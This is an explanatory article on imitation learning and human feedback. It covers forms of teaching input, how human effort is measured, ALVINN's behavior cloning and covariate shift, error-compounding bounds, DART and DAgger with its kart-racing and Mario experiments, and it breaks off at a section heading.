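# How much human input an agent needs: per-step teaching, interventions, preferences and one-off demonstrations

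## What a human teacher can give, and how the effort is counted

Learning from human input is a branch of machine learning in which a person supplies the information a system needs to learn a task that involves a series of decisions. The person may perform the task, correct the system's actions or judge its behavior. Researchers have trained cars, robots, game players and language models this way since the 1980s. The human effort required varies widely by method, from a few minutes of recorded work to sitting beside the machine for as long as it learns.

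The *agent* is the system that learns, such as a program learning to steer a car. At each step it is in some *state*, here the car's position on the road and its speed, which the program measures with a camera and a speedometer. It then picks an *action*, here a steering angle. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. One attempt at the task produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. The number of steps in the trajectory is the *horizon*, written T. A program that picks a steering angle ten times a second makes 600 choices in a one-minute drive, so T = 600.

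An agent can learn with very little human help if someone first writes a *reward* function R, which gives a number for each action in each state. *Reinforcement learning* is the search, by trial and error, for the policy π that collects the most reward on average:

π* = the policy π that maximizes E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ], summed over the steps t of one attempt

Here s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, E is the average over the trajectories that π produces, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. R is hard to write well. If the car gets one point for every step inside its lane, it can get the maximum score by never moving. Human input is one way to avoid this problem. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes standard imitation learning as the same decision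 problem with R replaced by a person's recorded actions.

### Five forms of input

In a *demonstration*, the person drives the car while a computer records. The agent receives the whole trajectory, which for the one-minute drive is 600 pairs of state and correct action. With a robot arm, the person often records demonstrations by *teleoperation*, controlling the robot remotely. The simplest way to use these recordings is *behavior cloning*, which trains the agent by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the state.

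With *per-step labels*, the agent drives and the person gives the correct steering angle at each moment. The agent therefore receives correct actions for states it reached by its own mistakes, such as a car already halfway over the line. A good driver's recordings contain few such states, and this mismatch between the states in the data and the states the agent reaches is called *covariate shift*. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) is the best-known method that collects labels this way.

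In a *takeover*, the person watches the agent drive, takes the wheel when the car drifts, brings it back and lets go. The agent receives the corrected stretch. Some methods also treat the person's inaction during the rest of the drive as a sign that the agent's actions there were good enough.

With *evaluative feedback*, the person watches the agent and presses a button for good or bad shortly after a move. The agent receives a score for what it has just done, but no information about what would have been better.

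For a *comparison*, the person watches two drives and picks the better one. The agent receives only that choice. Researchers commonly use such choices to train a *reward model*, a learned function that predicts human judgements and replaces the missing R.

A person can also give hints such as "a little further left" without knowing the right angle, which Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2022) discuss at length in *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics*. Zhang and colleagues include naming intermediate goals, videos of people with no record of their actions, and data on where a person looks.

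*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) measures how much information one response can contain by counting the possible answers to a single request. If the car has only four commands, a demonstration of T steps is one of 4^T possible sequences, while a thumbs up or down is one of two possible answers, as is a comparison. A demonstration can therefore contain at most 2T bits, or 1,200 for the one-minute drive, and either judgement at most one bit. Real drives contain far less than the maximum because each command is mostly the same as the one before, but they still contain much more than a judgement. An agent that learns only that the second drive was better must work out which of the 600 choices in that drive made the difference, usually by practising alone. Celemin and colleagues note that this practice can itself be a bottleneck on physical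 robots, which can't be sped up like a simulation.

### When the person is involved, and what the person supplies

These methods differ in when the person is involved, either once before learning starts or throughout, and in whether the person supplies actions or judgements. These differences are independent, so a person can supply either kind of input on either schedule. People often combine them into one spectrum, with a teacher who labels every step at one end, a teacher who demonstrates once and leaves at the other, and comparisons somewhere between.

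| | Once, before learning | Throughout learning |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Recorded demonstrations | Per-step labels; takeovers |
| Judgements | Scores or comparisons of stored drives | Evaluative feedback; comparisons of the agent's latest drives |

Comparisons appear twice because the same form of input can place very different demands on a panel's time. A panel could rank a stack of old recordings in an afternoon without ever seeing the agent drive, or it could come back every week to review the newest drives.

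*Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (Cui, Koppol and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes offline learners, which collect one set of data and do not change while the person is teaching, from online learners, which update between rounds. Offline learning takes less of the teacher's time, but online learning lets the teacher see what the agent still gets wrong and aim the next lesson there. A system can update at any frequency between these extremes. A teacher can also give advice before the situation arises. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) points out that a rule such as "brake if someone is on the crossing" states when it applies, so the teacher does not have to stay concentrated to deliver it at the right moment.

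Celemin and colleagues give the clearest scheme for classifying the content of feedback. They separate feedback that evaluates behavior from feedback about the actions or states themselves, and split each kind into absolute and relative. Among evaluations, a score for a turn is absolute and a choice between two drives is relative. Among feedback on actions, "set the wheel to ten degrees" is absolute and "further left" is relative. One-off demonstrations fall outside their scheme because they survey only methods that keep a teacher in the loop. Zhang and colleagues instead survey guidance other than reward functions and step-by-step demonstrations, so they focus on evaluative feedback and comparisons and treat behavior cloning and DAgger as background.

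Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, go further and use nine dimensions. Several matter for how much effort teaching takes: whether the person offers feedback unasked or answers a request, whether it concerns behavior the person has seen or only imagined, and whether it applies to a step, a segment or a whole attempt. Researchers still disagree about how to class corrections. Celemin and colleagues class a corrective demonstration as absolute, because the person gives the full correct action, while Metz and colleagues class corrections as relative, because they refer to something the agent did. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also treats corrections as relative, defining a correction as a change that improves an existing trajectory, whereas a demonstration depends on no earlier trajectory. Treating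 corrections as relative is probably more useful for planning a person's working day, since a person can give them only once there is an agent to correct.

### Measures of effort that disagree

"Less human input" may mean fewer labels, fewer minutes, less skill or less time on call. For the same one-minute drive, suppose a label takes three seconds, the person takes over twice for three seconds each time, and someone scoring the drive presses a button twelve times. The figures below are invented, but they show how much these measures can differ.

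| Form | Inputs recorded | Time driving or labelling | Time watching | Must the person know the right action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 600 actions | 1 minute | none | Yes, and perform it |
| Per-step labels | 600 actions | 30 minutes | included in labelling | Yes |
| Takeovers | 60 actions | 6 seconds | 54 seconds | Yes, and perform it at short notice |
| Evaluative feedback | 12 scores | a few seconds | 1 minute | No |
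| Comparison | 1 choice | a few seconds | 2 minutes | No |

The comparison needs the fewest inputs, and the demonstration needs 600 times as many. But the comparison takes twice as long as the demonstration, because the person has to watch two drives. Shorter clips would reduce that time. The table covers only one attempt, so it doesn't show how many attempts each method needs before the car can drive.

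Celemin and colleagues list many studies that report the number of interactions or interventions, and they observe that this number tends to rise and fall with effort. But the same count can represent different amounts of work. If a person wrongly punishes a good turn, the agent may need many further scores to recover, since a score doesn't specify the right action. If the person instead gives a wrong steering angle, the mistake is easier to repair, because they can see its effect and add correct labels until these outnumber the wrong one.

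Counting only the time a person spends correcting an agent leaves out the time spent watching it. A person who decides when to take over has to watch the whole time with hands near the wheel, even on a drive that needs no correction. Alternatively, the system can call for help when its own estimate of risk or uncertainty is high. One person can then look after several robots, but Celemin and colleagues warn that someone who has turned to other work does not react at once and needs time to get back into the situation. Some studies therefore count the time people spend switching as well as the time they spend correcting.

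Teaching also takes skill, which limits who can do it. Celemin and colleagues rank the interactive forms by the expertise they need. Corrective demonstrations need the most and contain the most information, followed by relative hints, then scores, and finally comparisons, which need and contain the least. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a shorter forerunner of the 2021 survey, describe the difference as one between performing a task and judging it. The later survey adds the example of a sports coach, who is useful despite being unable to match the athlete. The ranking holds well for driving, where most passengers can tell a smooth ride from a rough one, but less well for tasks where judging also takes training. Metz and colleagues give coding as an example of a task that needs feedback from domain experts, and an expert's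 hour costs more than a passenger's.

Effort also includes mental load, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. In the most common one, the NASA Task Load Index, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Celemin and colleagues expect relative feedback to be less mentally demanding for the teacher than absolute feedback because it contains less information. This is plausible, but the experiment by Koppol and colleagues gives some reason to doubt it.

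Koppol and colleagues recruited people online and analyzed results from 144 of them. Half worked with a simple game in which a spacecraft must land upright between two flags. Each participant taught in four ways: flying the craft with four keys, giving a thumbs up or down to a video of a flight, choosing the better of two flights, and marking the best portion of one flight with a slider. Choosing between two flights took longer than flying the craft or giving a thumbs up or down, and participants were less confident in their choices. Marking the best portion took longest and felt hardest. When asked which method they would rather use, participants ranked flying first and choosing between flights second. The other half captioned images. They liked giving a thumbs up or down best and ranked writing the caption themselves third.

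How hard a job felt also didn't always match its measured mental load. During every task, participants had to press a key whenever a circle turned pink, and slow reactions were taken as a sign of high load. In the captioning task, people rated marking part of an image as the hardest of the four jobs, but they reacted to the circle fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people spent longer on the hard job and so had more chances to notice the circle.

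The study doesn't show that demonstrations are easy in general, because four keys are simpler to control than a robot arm with many joints. Celemin and colleagues point out that people find it very hard to correct a machine whose controls are numerous or unintuitive. The participants also answered only five questions of each type, about flights that Koppol and colleagues had prepared by hand, so the study measured the experience of teaching without an actual learner. It is still evidence against judging effort by the number of key presses.

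No agreed unit has replaced that habit. Cui and colleagues found that researchers mostly measure teaching effort by duration, self-reported load or both. They argue that duration alone misses much of the burden and that self-reports vary enormously between people. They cite one attempt at a better measure, which scores the effort of a comparison by how long it takes, how complex the question is and how closely it resembles earlier questions. This measure applies only to comparisons, so it cannot measure the effort of an hour spent at the controls.

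## Demonstrations given once: a car that learned to steer from recorded driving

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its developer, the computer scientist Dean Pomerleau, eventually needed only four or five minutes of human driving to teach it a road. The driver had no part in the learning after that. ALVINN is the classic example of behavior cloning, and it also exposed the method's main weakness, covariate shift.

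The first version learned from computer-generated pictures of roads and used no human driving. In *ALVINN* (1989), Pomerleau reported training the network on 1,200 of these pictures. The program that drew each picture also calculated the correct steering direction for it. After 40 passes through the pictures, the network steered the van along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second.

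Training on computer-drawn pictures saved the driver's time but not the programmer's, because the drawing program had nearly 200 parameters for things like road curvature, shadows and obstacles. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), Pomerleau concluded that multi-lane and off-road driving would need a prohibitively complex version of the program. The pictures also had to match the real road closely. A network trained on roads with gentle bends steered badly on sharp ones.

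### Five minutes at the wheel

The later version learned from a person, as Pomerleau (1991) describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. While someone drives, a computer takes images from the van's camera, shrinks them to 30 by 32 pixels and stores each with the driver's steering direction. The network has 960 inputs, one per pixel, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs, which represent steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Training pushes the outputs toward a bell-shaped curve centered on the driver's direction, so two nearly identical views of the road need only slightly different outputs. This makes the task easier to learn.

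In 1991, a person trained the network by driving at about 4 miles per hour for five minutes. Training took about 50 rounds, each with one new camera image. By the time of the thesis, it took about 100 rounds of 2.5 seconds each, or roughly four minutes, at speeds from 5 to 55 miles per hour. The person therefore supplied about 100 images in total, each with one steering direction. Networks trained this way drove on a dirt access road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

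However, four minutes of driving taught a network only one kind of road, and each new kind required another drive. On highways the hidden units came to respond to painted lines, and on unlined roads to road edges and road-shaped patches of similar brightness. No one had programmed these features, but a network that relied on them couldn't handle a road that widened from one lane to two. Smaller changes could also cause errors. In an example Pomerleau gives, a guardrail appeared where the training images had grass, and the network's steering direction shifted badly.

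### Why good driving was not enough

Pomerleau recognized the main difficulty before he had trained on any real driving. His 1989 paper noted that the network needed examples of returning to the road center after a mistake, as well as examples of accurate driving. A person who keeps the van centered never demonstrates a recovery, so the network has no examples of what to do once it has drifted half a meter to one side.

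The second difficulty was repetition. The network trained continuously as the person drove, so a long straight stretch gave it hundreds of seconds of nearly identical examples, and it lost what it had learned about bends.

Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose to supply the missing examples of recovery, but rejected the idea. Someone would have to switch learning off while the van left the center and on while it came back, or the network would learn to swerve off the road too. The driver would also have to repeat the maneuver in many situations, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

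### Recoveries made from shifted images

Pomerleau instead altered the recorded images in software so that the van appeared to be in the wrong place. In the 1991 version, the program shifted each image seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 0.25 meters, turning one recorded image into 15 training examples. The thesis version used 14 random shifts of up to 0.6 meters either way, combined with rotations of up to 6 degrees.

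The method treats the ground as flat. For each pixel in the new image, the program works out which point on the ground it would show, finds that point in the original image and copies its brightness. Some points lie outside the original image, and the first method of filling them in smeared the painted lines sideways. The length of the smear was a good clue to the correct steering direction, so the network learned to use it and then performed poorly on real roads, where there was no smear. Pomerleau then filled the gaps by extending features parallel to the van's heading, which cut the average steering error by 37% on 100 test images.

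Each shifted image also needs a new steering direction, since the person's original one would keep the van off-center. The program assumes that the person was steering toward a point in the middle of the road, at a distance l ahead. It then calculates the arc that would take the displaced van to the same point:

r = (l² + d²) / 2d

Here r is the radius of the arc, and d is how far to the side of the target the van would end up if it drove straight ahead for the distance l. Suppose the road is straight, the target is 30 meters ahead and the shifted image puts the van half a meter to one side. Then r = (900 + 0.25) / 1, or about 900 meters, a very gentle turn back. Pomerleau found that a target two to three seconds ahead gave stable driving and turns similar to those of human drivers in an earlier study.

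To deal with repetition, the program stored 200 examples and replaced only some of them each round. In the thesis version, it chose replacements that kept the average steering direction close to straight ahead.

Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 meters of bicycle path, after training each on a different 150-meter stretch that ended in a long right turn. The first network saw only unaltered images and soon drove off the right side of the path. The second was trained with shifted images and used a fifteenth as many real images as the first. It stayed on the path, but averaged 28.9 centimeters right of center, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimeters. The third network, which had both the shifted images and the store of old examples, averaged 2.7 centimeters from the center, with a standard deviation of 14.8 centimeters.

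This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but weaker evidence that the first network failed because its training data lacked recoveries. Pomerleau blamed the failure on the right turn at the end of training, which had biased the network toward turning right. The shifted images addressed both problems, so the test can't separate their effects.

The shifted images required almost no extra work from the driver, who drove normally. Pomerleau supplied the examples of recovery himself by writing down the camera geometry and a rule for steering back. He could do this because a sideways shift changes a road image in a predictable way. It would be much harder to calculate what a camera would see, and what a robot's hand should do, after the robot had knocked over a cup.

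### The objective and its blind spot

Behavior cloning can be written as a single line. Let π_E be the demonstrator's policy and let ℓ(s, π) measure how far policy π departs from the demonstrator's action in state s. Behavior cloning picks

π̂ = the policy π that minimizes E[ ℓ(s, π) ], with states s drawn from the demonstrator's own trajectories

Performance on the road depends on the same average taken over the states that π̂ reaches when it drives. Covariate shift makes the two averages differ, so a low value of the first doesn't guarantee a low value of the second.

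More recordings of the same kind may not help. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a simple steering policy for a video game that drove off the road even after training on a very large set of recordings. The policy had not merely memorized its examples, since its error was almost as low on recordings held back from training as on the training recordings. It predicted the driver's steering well in situations the driver had been in, but failed in the situations its own steering led to.

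### How one mistake can cost the rest of the drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad this can get. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the average total cost when policy π runs for T steps. Let ε be the agent's error rate on the expert's states, meaning how often it picks a different action there. Then

J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + T²ε

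The argument assumes that the agent and the expert start in the same state. Until the agent first picks a different action, it visits the same states as the expert and incurs the same cost. If ε_t is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε_t.

After that mistake, the agent may be in states that appear nowhere in the recordings. A low error rate on the expert's states puts no limit on what it does there, so the worst case is a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Counting step t itself, there are T − t + 1 of these, which is never more than T. Adding up over all the steps at which the first mistake could happen gives

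extra cost ≤ Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T × Tε = T²ε

The last part holds because ε is the average of the ε_t, so they add up to Tε. One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps a mistake can affect.

For a one-minute drive with 600 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, Tε is 0.6, so the agent would average fewer than one mistake per drive if mistakes did not affect later steps. The bound allows an extra cost of 360, which is more than half the number of steps in the drive.

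The worst case can occur. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially*, an online explainer, gives a three-state example that is easy to adapt to driving. Suppose the only difficult choice in a 600-step drive is the first, when the car must take the correct exit from a parking lot, and the wrong exit leads to a road with no way back. An agent that gets this choice wrong 60% of the time and is perfect afterwards has an average error rate of 0.6/600, or one in a thousand. But in 60% of drives it is off route for all 600 steps, so the expected number of off-route steps is 360. If the same error rate were spread evenly over the drive and every mistake were still permanent, that number would be at most about 180, because fewer steps remain after a later mistake.

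Most driving mistakes are not permanent, so Bagnell recommends treating T as an effective horizon that reflects how long a mistake can affect what follows. If the car always gets back to the center within 20 steps, 0.6 mistakes per drive put it off center for about 12 steps, not hundreds. Whether it gets back depends on what the agent has learned about recovering, and clean recordings contain no recoveries to learn from. Having an expert label the agent's own states can reduce the growth of error with T from quadratic to linear, and a 2024 reanalysis casts doubt on how often behavior cloning suffers quadratic growth.

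### An example with exact numbers

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, the paper that introduced DAgger, quote an example by Matti Kääriäinen from 2006 in which the damage can be calculated exactly. A program predicts a sequence one item at a time, and during training it always sees the correct previous item. Its error rate is then ε. At test time it sees its own previous output instead, and the expected number of mistakes over T items is

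T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 produces this formula. The program learns to output the opposite of the previous item, and slips with probability ε. After one slip it is out of step with the true sequence, so every later output is wrong until a second slip happens to put it back in step. If p_t is the chance that output t is wrong, then

p_t = p_(t−1) (1 − ε) + (1 − p_(t−1)) ε

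The first term covers an output that was already wrong and stays wrong, and the second covers a new slip. Starting from p_0 = 0, this gives p_t = (1 − (1 − 2ε)^t) / 2, and summing p_t from t = 1 to T gives the formula above.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the program makes about 29 mistakes, compared with 1 if it were given the correct previous item each time.

| Length T | Mistakes if every previous item is correct | Mistakes on its own outputs | Bound T²ε |
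|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 10,000 |

Making a short sequence ten times longer multiplies the mistakes by more than fifty. The growth slows for longer sequences because the program in this example can't be wrong more than about half the time. The bound of 10,000 mistakes in the last row is useless because the sequence has only 1,000 items. The T²ε result is most informative when Tε is well below 1, so that most attempts contain no mistakes.

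### When the action is a number

The bound counts each action as either matching the expert's or not. A steering angle is continuous, so a learned policy will almost never match the expert's exactly. *Why Continuous Behavioral Cloning Fails Exponentially* explains a 2025 theorem by Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, who showed that with continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with T, even in an environment that naturally damps disturbances.

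The argument uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. In driving terms, they are two cars that an expert keeps exactly on the center line. The cars need opposite corrections for the same drift, but the expert never drifts, so the recordings don't show which correction each car needs. A smooth policy has to extrapolate and will correct both cars in the same direction. In one of them, that correction is wrong, so a tiny drift grows and leads to a larger wrong correction.

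This worst case applies to policies that vary smoothly with the state, use only the current state, and add the same kind of randomness everywhere. Many current robot policies don't fit that description. Some carry out a short run of actions before checking the state again, which interrupts the cycle of drift and wrong correction. The theorem still helps explain Pomerleau's contribution. His steering rule supplied the direction of the correction, which recordings of perfectly centered driving don't contain.

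### Disturbing the demonstrator on purpose

If no one can write such a rule, the person can supply the recoveries while demonstrating. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to the controls as a person operates the robot. The noise pushes the robot slightly off course, and the recording captures the person's correction. Because the computer makes the mistake, the person doesn't have to demonstrate it as Pomerleau's swerving driver did, and the agent learns only from the actions the person chose.

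The noise should resemble the mistakes the trained robot will make, but those are unknown until the robot has been trained. Laskey and colleagues handle this in rounds. They collect some demonstrations, train a policy π̂ on them, and compare its action with the person's action a in each recorded state s:

V = average of (π̂(s) − a)(π̂(s) − a)ᵀ over the recorded states

V is a matrix that describes the size and direction of the policy's errors. If the robot tends to err sideways, the noise in the next round will push mostly sideways. The researchers then scale V to match a guess at the final policy's total error and collect more demonstrations. They scale it because the early policy's errors may be a poor guide to that total.

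In simulated walking tasks, with a program as the demonstrator, training with this noise matched DAgger's performance. On the humanoid figure, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during training, while DAgger ran policies that earned 80% less than the demonstrator. The difference matters for physical robots, which can break. Laskey and colleagues also had four people teach a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and reach an object. When trained with noise, the robot performed 62% better on average than with ordinary behavior cloning.

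Adding noise makes each demonstration harder, because the robot doesn't move exactly as the person directs. The person also has to stay for more than one round, or come back, so that the noise can be adjusted. Laskey and colleagues argue that this is still less demanding than labeling the agent's own states, since the robot stays close to the path the person intended. To prove that noise reduces a bound on covariate shift, they assume that the disturbance doesn't change how the demonstrator acts. They acknowledge that this may not hold for people, and a demonstrator who overreacts to each push will teach the robot to do the same.

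### Adding the noise afterwards

Wang and Kantor's *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (September 2026) adds the noise by computer after the demonstration, so the expert works undisturbed. A program places the robot at points near the recorded path and calculates a smooth motion back to it. This is close to what Pomerleau did with the van, but the program also estimates how far from the path those points should be.

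The program uses the trained policy itself to estimate how far the robot would stray if the policy acted alone. This is a diffusion policy, which produces actions by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. The program adds some noise to a recorded expert action and has the policy remove it, which gives an action partway between the expert's and the policy's own. It runs a simulated robot on these blends, gradually increasing the policy's share, and bases its estimate on those runs.

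Wang and Kantor tested this on simulated arms reaching through narrow, cluttered spaces. They began with 500 demonstrations and added interventions, in which the expert takes over when the arm is stuck or about to collide. They applied the noise only to these interventions. On a flat, three-jointed arm, behavior cloning succeeded in 68.0% of attempts. One round of interventions raised this to 79.9% without noise and 82.0% with it, and five rounds raised it to 87.3% and 89.3%. Averaged over the rounds, the noise added 2.8 percentage points, about as much as the best of several fixed noise levels they tried. Most of the improvement over behavior cloning therefore came from the interventions.

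In a more realistic simulation of reaching for an engine lever, the noise seemed to matter more. Behavior cloning succeeded 58.0% of the time, and two rounds of interventions alone barely changed that rate. With noise, the rate was 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, but the standard errors were four to five percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The program changed only the recorded joint positions and reused the original camera image, whereas Pomerleau had redrawn the image to match.

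This method spares the demonstrator the unpleasant part of DART, but an expert still has to watch the robot and take over when it gets into trouble. In these experiments the expert was a motion-planning program with access to the simulator's internal data, so the method neither took nor saved any person's time. Wang and Kantor leave trials with human teachers to future work.

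## A correct action for every step: the racing kart

Another way to get examples of recovery is to let the agent make its own mistakes and have a person say what it should have done. In each round of DAgger, the agent attempts the task, an expert gives the right action for every state it visits, and the agent retrains on everything collected so far. Ross and colleagues tested the method in 2011 on a kart-racing game, with a human expert who supplied about 20,000 steering labels. The agent learned to stay on a track that a cloned policy kept falling off. Later experiments gave conflicting results on how well people can supply such labels.

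Bagnell describes an earlier, simpler method that trains a separate policy for each step. To collect data for step 2, the agent takes the first step alone and the expert then takes over, so the recording starts wherever the agent ended up. Each policy therefore trains on the kind of states it will encounter when it runs, and errors stop compounding. But a one-minute drive would need 600 policies, trained one after another, while DAgger needs only one.

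### The algorithm line by line

Let π_E be the expert's policy, π̂_i the agent's policy in round i, and D the dataset.

1. Start with an empty D and any policy π̂_1.
2. In each round i, from 1 to N, form the mixed policy π_i = β_i π_E + (1 − β_i) π̂_i.
3. Run π_i for T steps, once or several times.
4. For every state s in these runs, record the pair (s, π_E(s)), where π_E(s) is the expert's action.
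5. Add the new pairs to D.
6. Train the next policy, π̂_(i+1), on all of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After N rounds, return the policy that does best in validation.

At each step, the car follows the expert's action with probability β_i, the mixing weight, and the agent's action otherwise. The program adds the expert's action to D either way. With β_1 = 1, the first round is an ordinary demonstration, so it doesn't matter which policy the algorithm starts with.

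In the simplest version, β is 0 from the second round on, so the agent has full control and the expert's steering is only recorded. β can also shrink gradually, for example by half each round. Early policies make many mistakes and reach states that better policies will never visit, so some help from the expert can make the first rounds more useful.

If the expert helped too much, the data would again come from states the expert had steered into. Even with β = 0.01, the expert has a 99.8% chance of acting at least once in 600 steps. Ross and colleagues' proof therefore requires the average of β over all rounds to approach zero.

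Line 6 uses all of D because a policy trained only on the latest corrections could lose its ability to handle earlier situations. Pomerleau's store of old road images served a similar purpose.

### What the guarantee says

Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the agent's policies satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π_E) + uTε + O(1)

As before, J is the average total cost of an attempt. O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. The *recovery cost*, u, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert acts from then on.

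The ε here is different from the one in behavior cloning's T²ε bound, which was the agent's error rate on the expert's states. For DAgger, take the states from all N rounds and find the single policy that best fits the expert's answers on them. ε is the average error of that policy:

ε = the minimum over policies π of (1/N) Σ_i E[ ℓ(s, π) ], with states s from the runs in round i

The minimum covers only policies the agent can learn, such as linear functions of an image's pixels. The error measure ℓ must be at least the probability that π and the expert choose different actions.

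This ε can be much larger than the one for cloning because it also covers difficult recoveries. If no available policy can handle both normal driving and the recoveries, ε stays large and the guarantee is weak.

The size of u depends on how quickly the expert can undo a mistake. Suppose a wrong turn of the wheel adds at most 20 to the total cost before the expert has the car centered again. With T = 600 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is then at most 12 plus the constant, compared with 360 under the cloning bound. If the cost only counts disagreements with the expert's choices, u is at most 1.

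But some mistakes can't be corrected. In the earlier parking-lot example, even a perfect driver can't return to the route after taking the wrong exit, so u is about 600. The uTε term is then as large as T²ε, and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

### Why the bound holds

The first half of the proof swaps the agent for the expert one step at a time. Let J_t be the average cost when the agent acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. J_0 is then the expert's cost and J_T the agent's, and the difference between them is a sum of small changes:

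J(π̂) − J(π_E) = Σ (J_t − J_(t−1)), summed over t = 1 to T

Compare J_t with J_(t−1). In both cases the agent acts for the first t − 1 steps and the expert acts after step t, so only step t differs. If the agent chooses the expert's action there, the two costs are the same. If it chooses another action, the difference is at most u. Let e_t be the chance of a different action at step t, in the states the agent reaches by itself. Then

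extra cost ≤ u Σ e_t = uTε

where ε is for now the average of the e_t. The expert never actually has to take over, because the swap is only a way of adding up costs. In the argument for behavior cloning, the first mistake could cost the rest of the attempt. Here, the agent's later mistakes appear in later terms of the sum.

This argument needs a policy that makes few errors on the states it visits. Training for that directly is hard because changing the policy also changes those states. The second half of the proof therefore treats the rounds as a repeated game. In each round, the agent's policy is fixed before the states it visits are known, and the penalty is the policy's average error on those states.

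The agent's *regret* is the average penalty it has received minus the average penalty of the single policy that is best in hindsight. Training on all the data so far amounts to choosing the policy that would have done best up to now. Under certain conditions, this makes the regret shrink roughly in proportion to 1/N. The average penalty is then the guarantee's ε plus a small regret, and at least one of the N policies must do as well as the average. After about T rounds, the regret is around 1/T, so it adds only a constant to the total penalty over T steps.

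This is why line 7 picks the best policy rather than the last one, although Bagnell writes that the last is often good enough in practice.

The theoretical guarantee needs an impractically large number of rounds, roughly proportional to uT, even with unlimited runs in each round. A lap in the kart experiment had about 1,000 steps, but Ross and colleagues used only 20 rounds. The proof also assumes a strongly convex error measure, meaning one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. This holds for suitable linear models but not for neural networks in general. Bagnell writes that the method works remarkably well even where this condition fails, so the case for using it rests largely on experiments.

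### Twenty laps with a human expert

Super Tux Kart is a racing game similar to Mario Kart. Ross and colleagues used a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. When it falls, the game puts it back in the center of the track. The kart moved at a fixed speed, and the agent chose only the steering, five times a second. The agent's policy was a linear function of the colors in a game image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. A human expert gave the correct steering as a joystick position between −1 and 1.

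Each round was one lap, or about 1,000 labeled images. After the first lap the agent did all the driving (β = 0), and the expert's steering went only into the dataset.

In this video game, as Bagnell describes, more recordings didn't help behavior cloning. The expert's laps were all very similar, and the cloned policy kept falling off the track three or four times per lap. DAgger's policy almost never fell off after five rounds, and never did after 15. SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes policies from different rounds, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

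A linear policy trained with DAgger succeeded where the same type of policy trained by cloning failed, so a linear function was not too simple for the task. This is clearer evidence about why cloning fails than Pomerleau's bicycle-path test, where one change to the training data addressed two problems at once.

At five labels a second, a round of 1,000 labels takes 200 seconds, so 20 rounds take about 67 minutes. The 15 rounds needed for a policy that never fell off take 50 minutes, and the first five take 17. These times assume that the expert labels at the speed of the game, and they exclude retraining and breaks. At three seconds per label, as in the invented driving example, 20,000 labels would take almost 17 hours.

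Twenty laps of demonstrations would also take 67 minutes, so DAgger's advantage in this test required no extra steering time. But the expert had to be available for every round and steer a kart that didn't respond.

### A planner in place of a person

The second test used Super Mario Bros., in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and gaps. The agent decided five times a second which of four buttons to press. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate exactly the result of each button press.

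The cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before reaching one, so its recordings didn't show what to do when Mario was already pressed against it. The policy trained with DAgger eventually learned to get unstuck. On stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long, Mario traveled an average distance of 3,030 with β halved each round and 2,980 with β = 0 after the first round.

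Ross and colleagues suggest that the difference was small because early policies left Mario stuck in one place, filling the dataset with nearly identical states. Occasional moves by the planner freed him and produced more varied data. The planner could easily label the duplicates, but a person would have had to keep pressing jump while Mario stayed stuck.

The test used 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds, or 100,000 in total. A person giving five labels per second would need 5.6 hours. Unlike a person, the planner has no reaction time and doesn't get tired or lose concentration. The Mario result therefore shows how useful correct labels on the agent's own states can be, but the test didn't measure whether a person could supply them.

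In a third test, the program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help with the next letter. This required no new human labeling, because the correct letter doesn't depend on earlier guesses and the existing transcriptions could supply every label. The program trained with DAgger identified 85.5% of letters correctly, compared with 83.6% for one that had always seen the correct previous letter in training.

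### Steering without control

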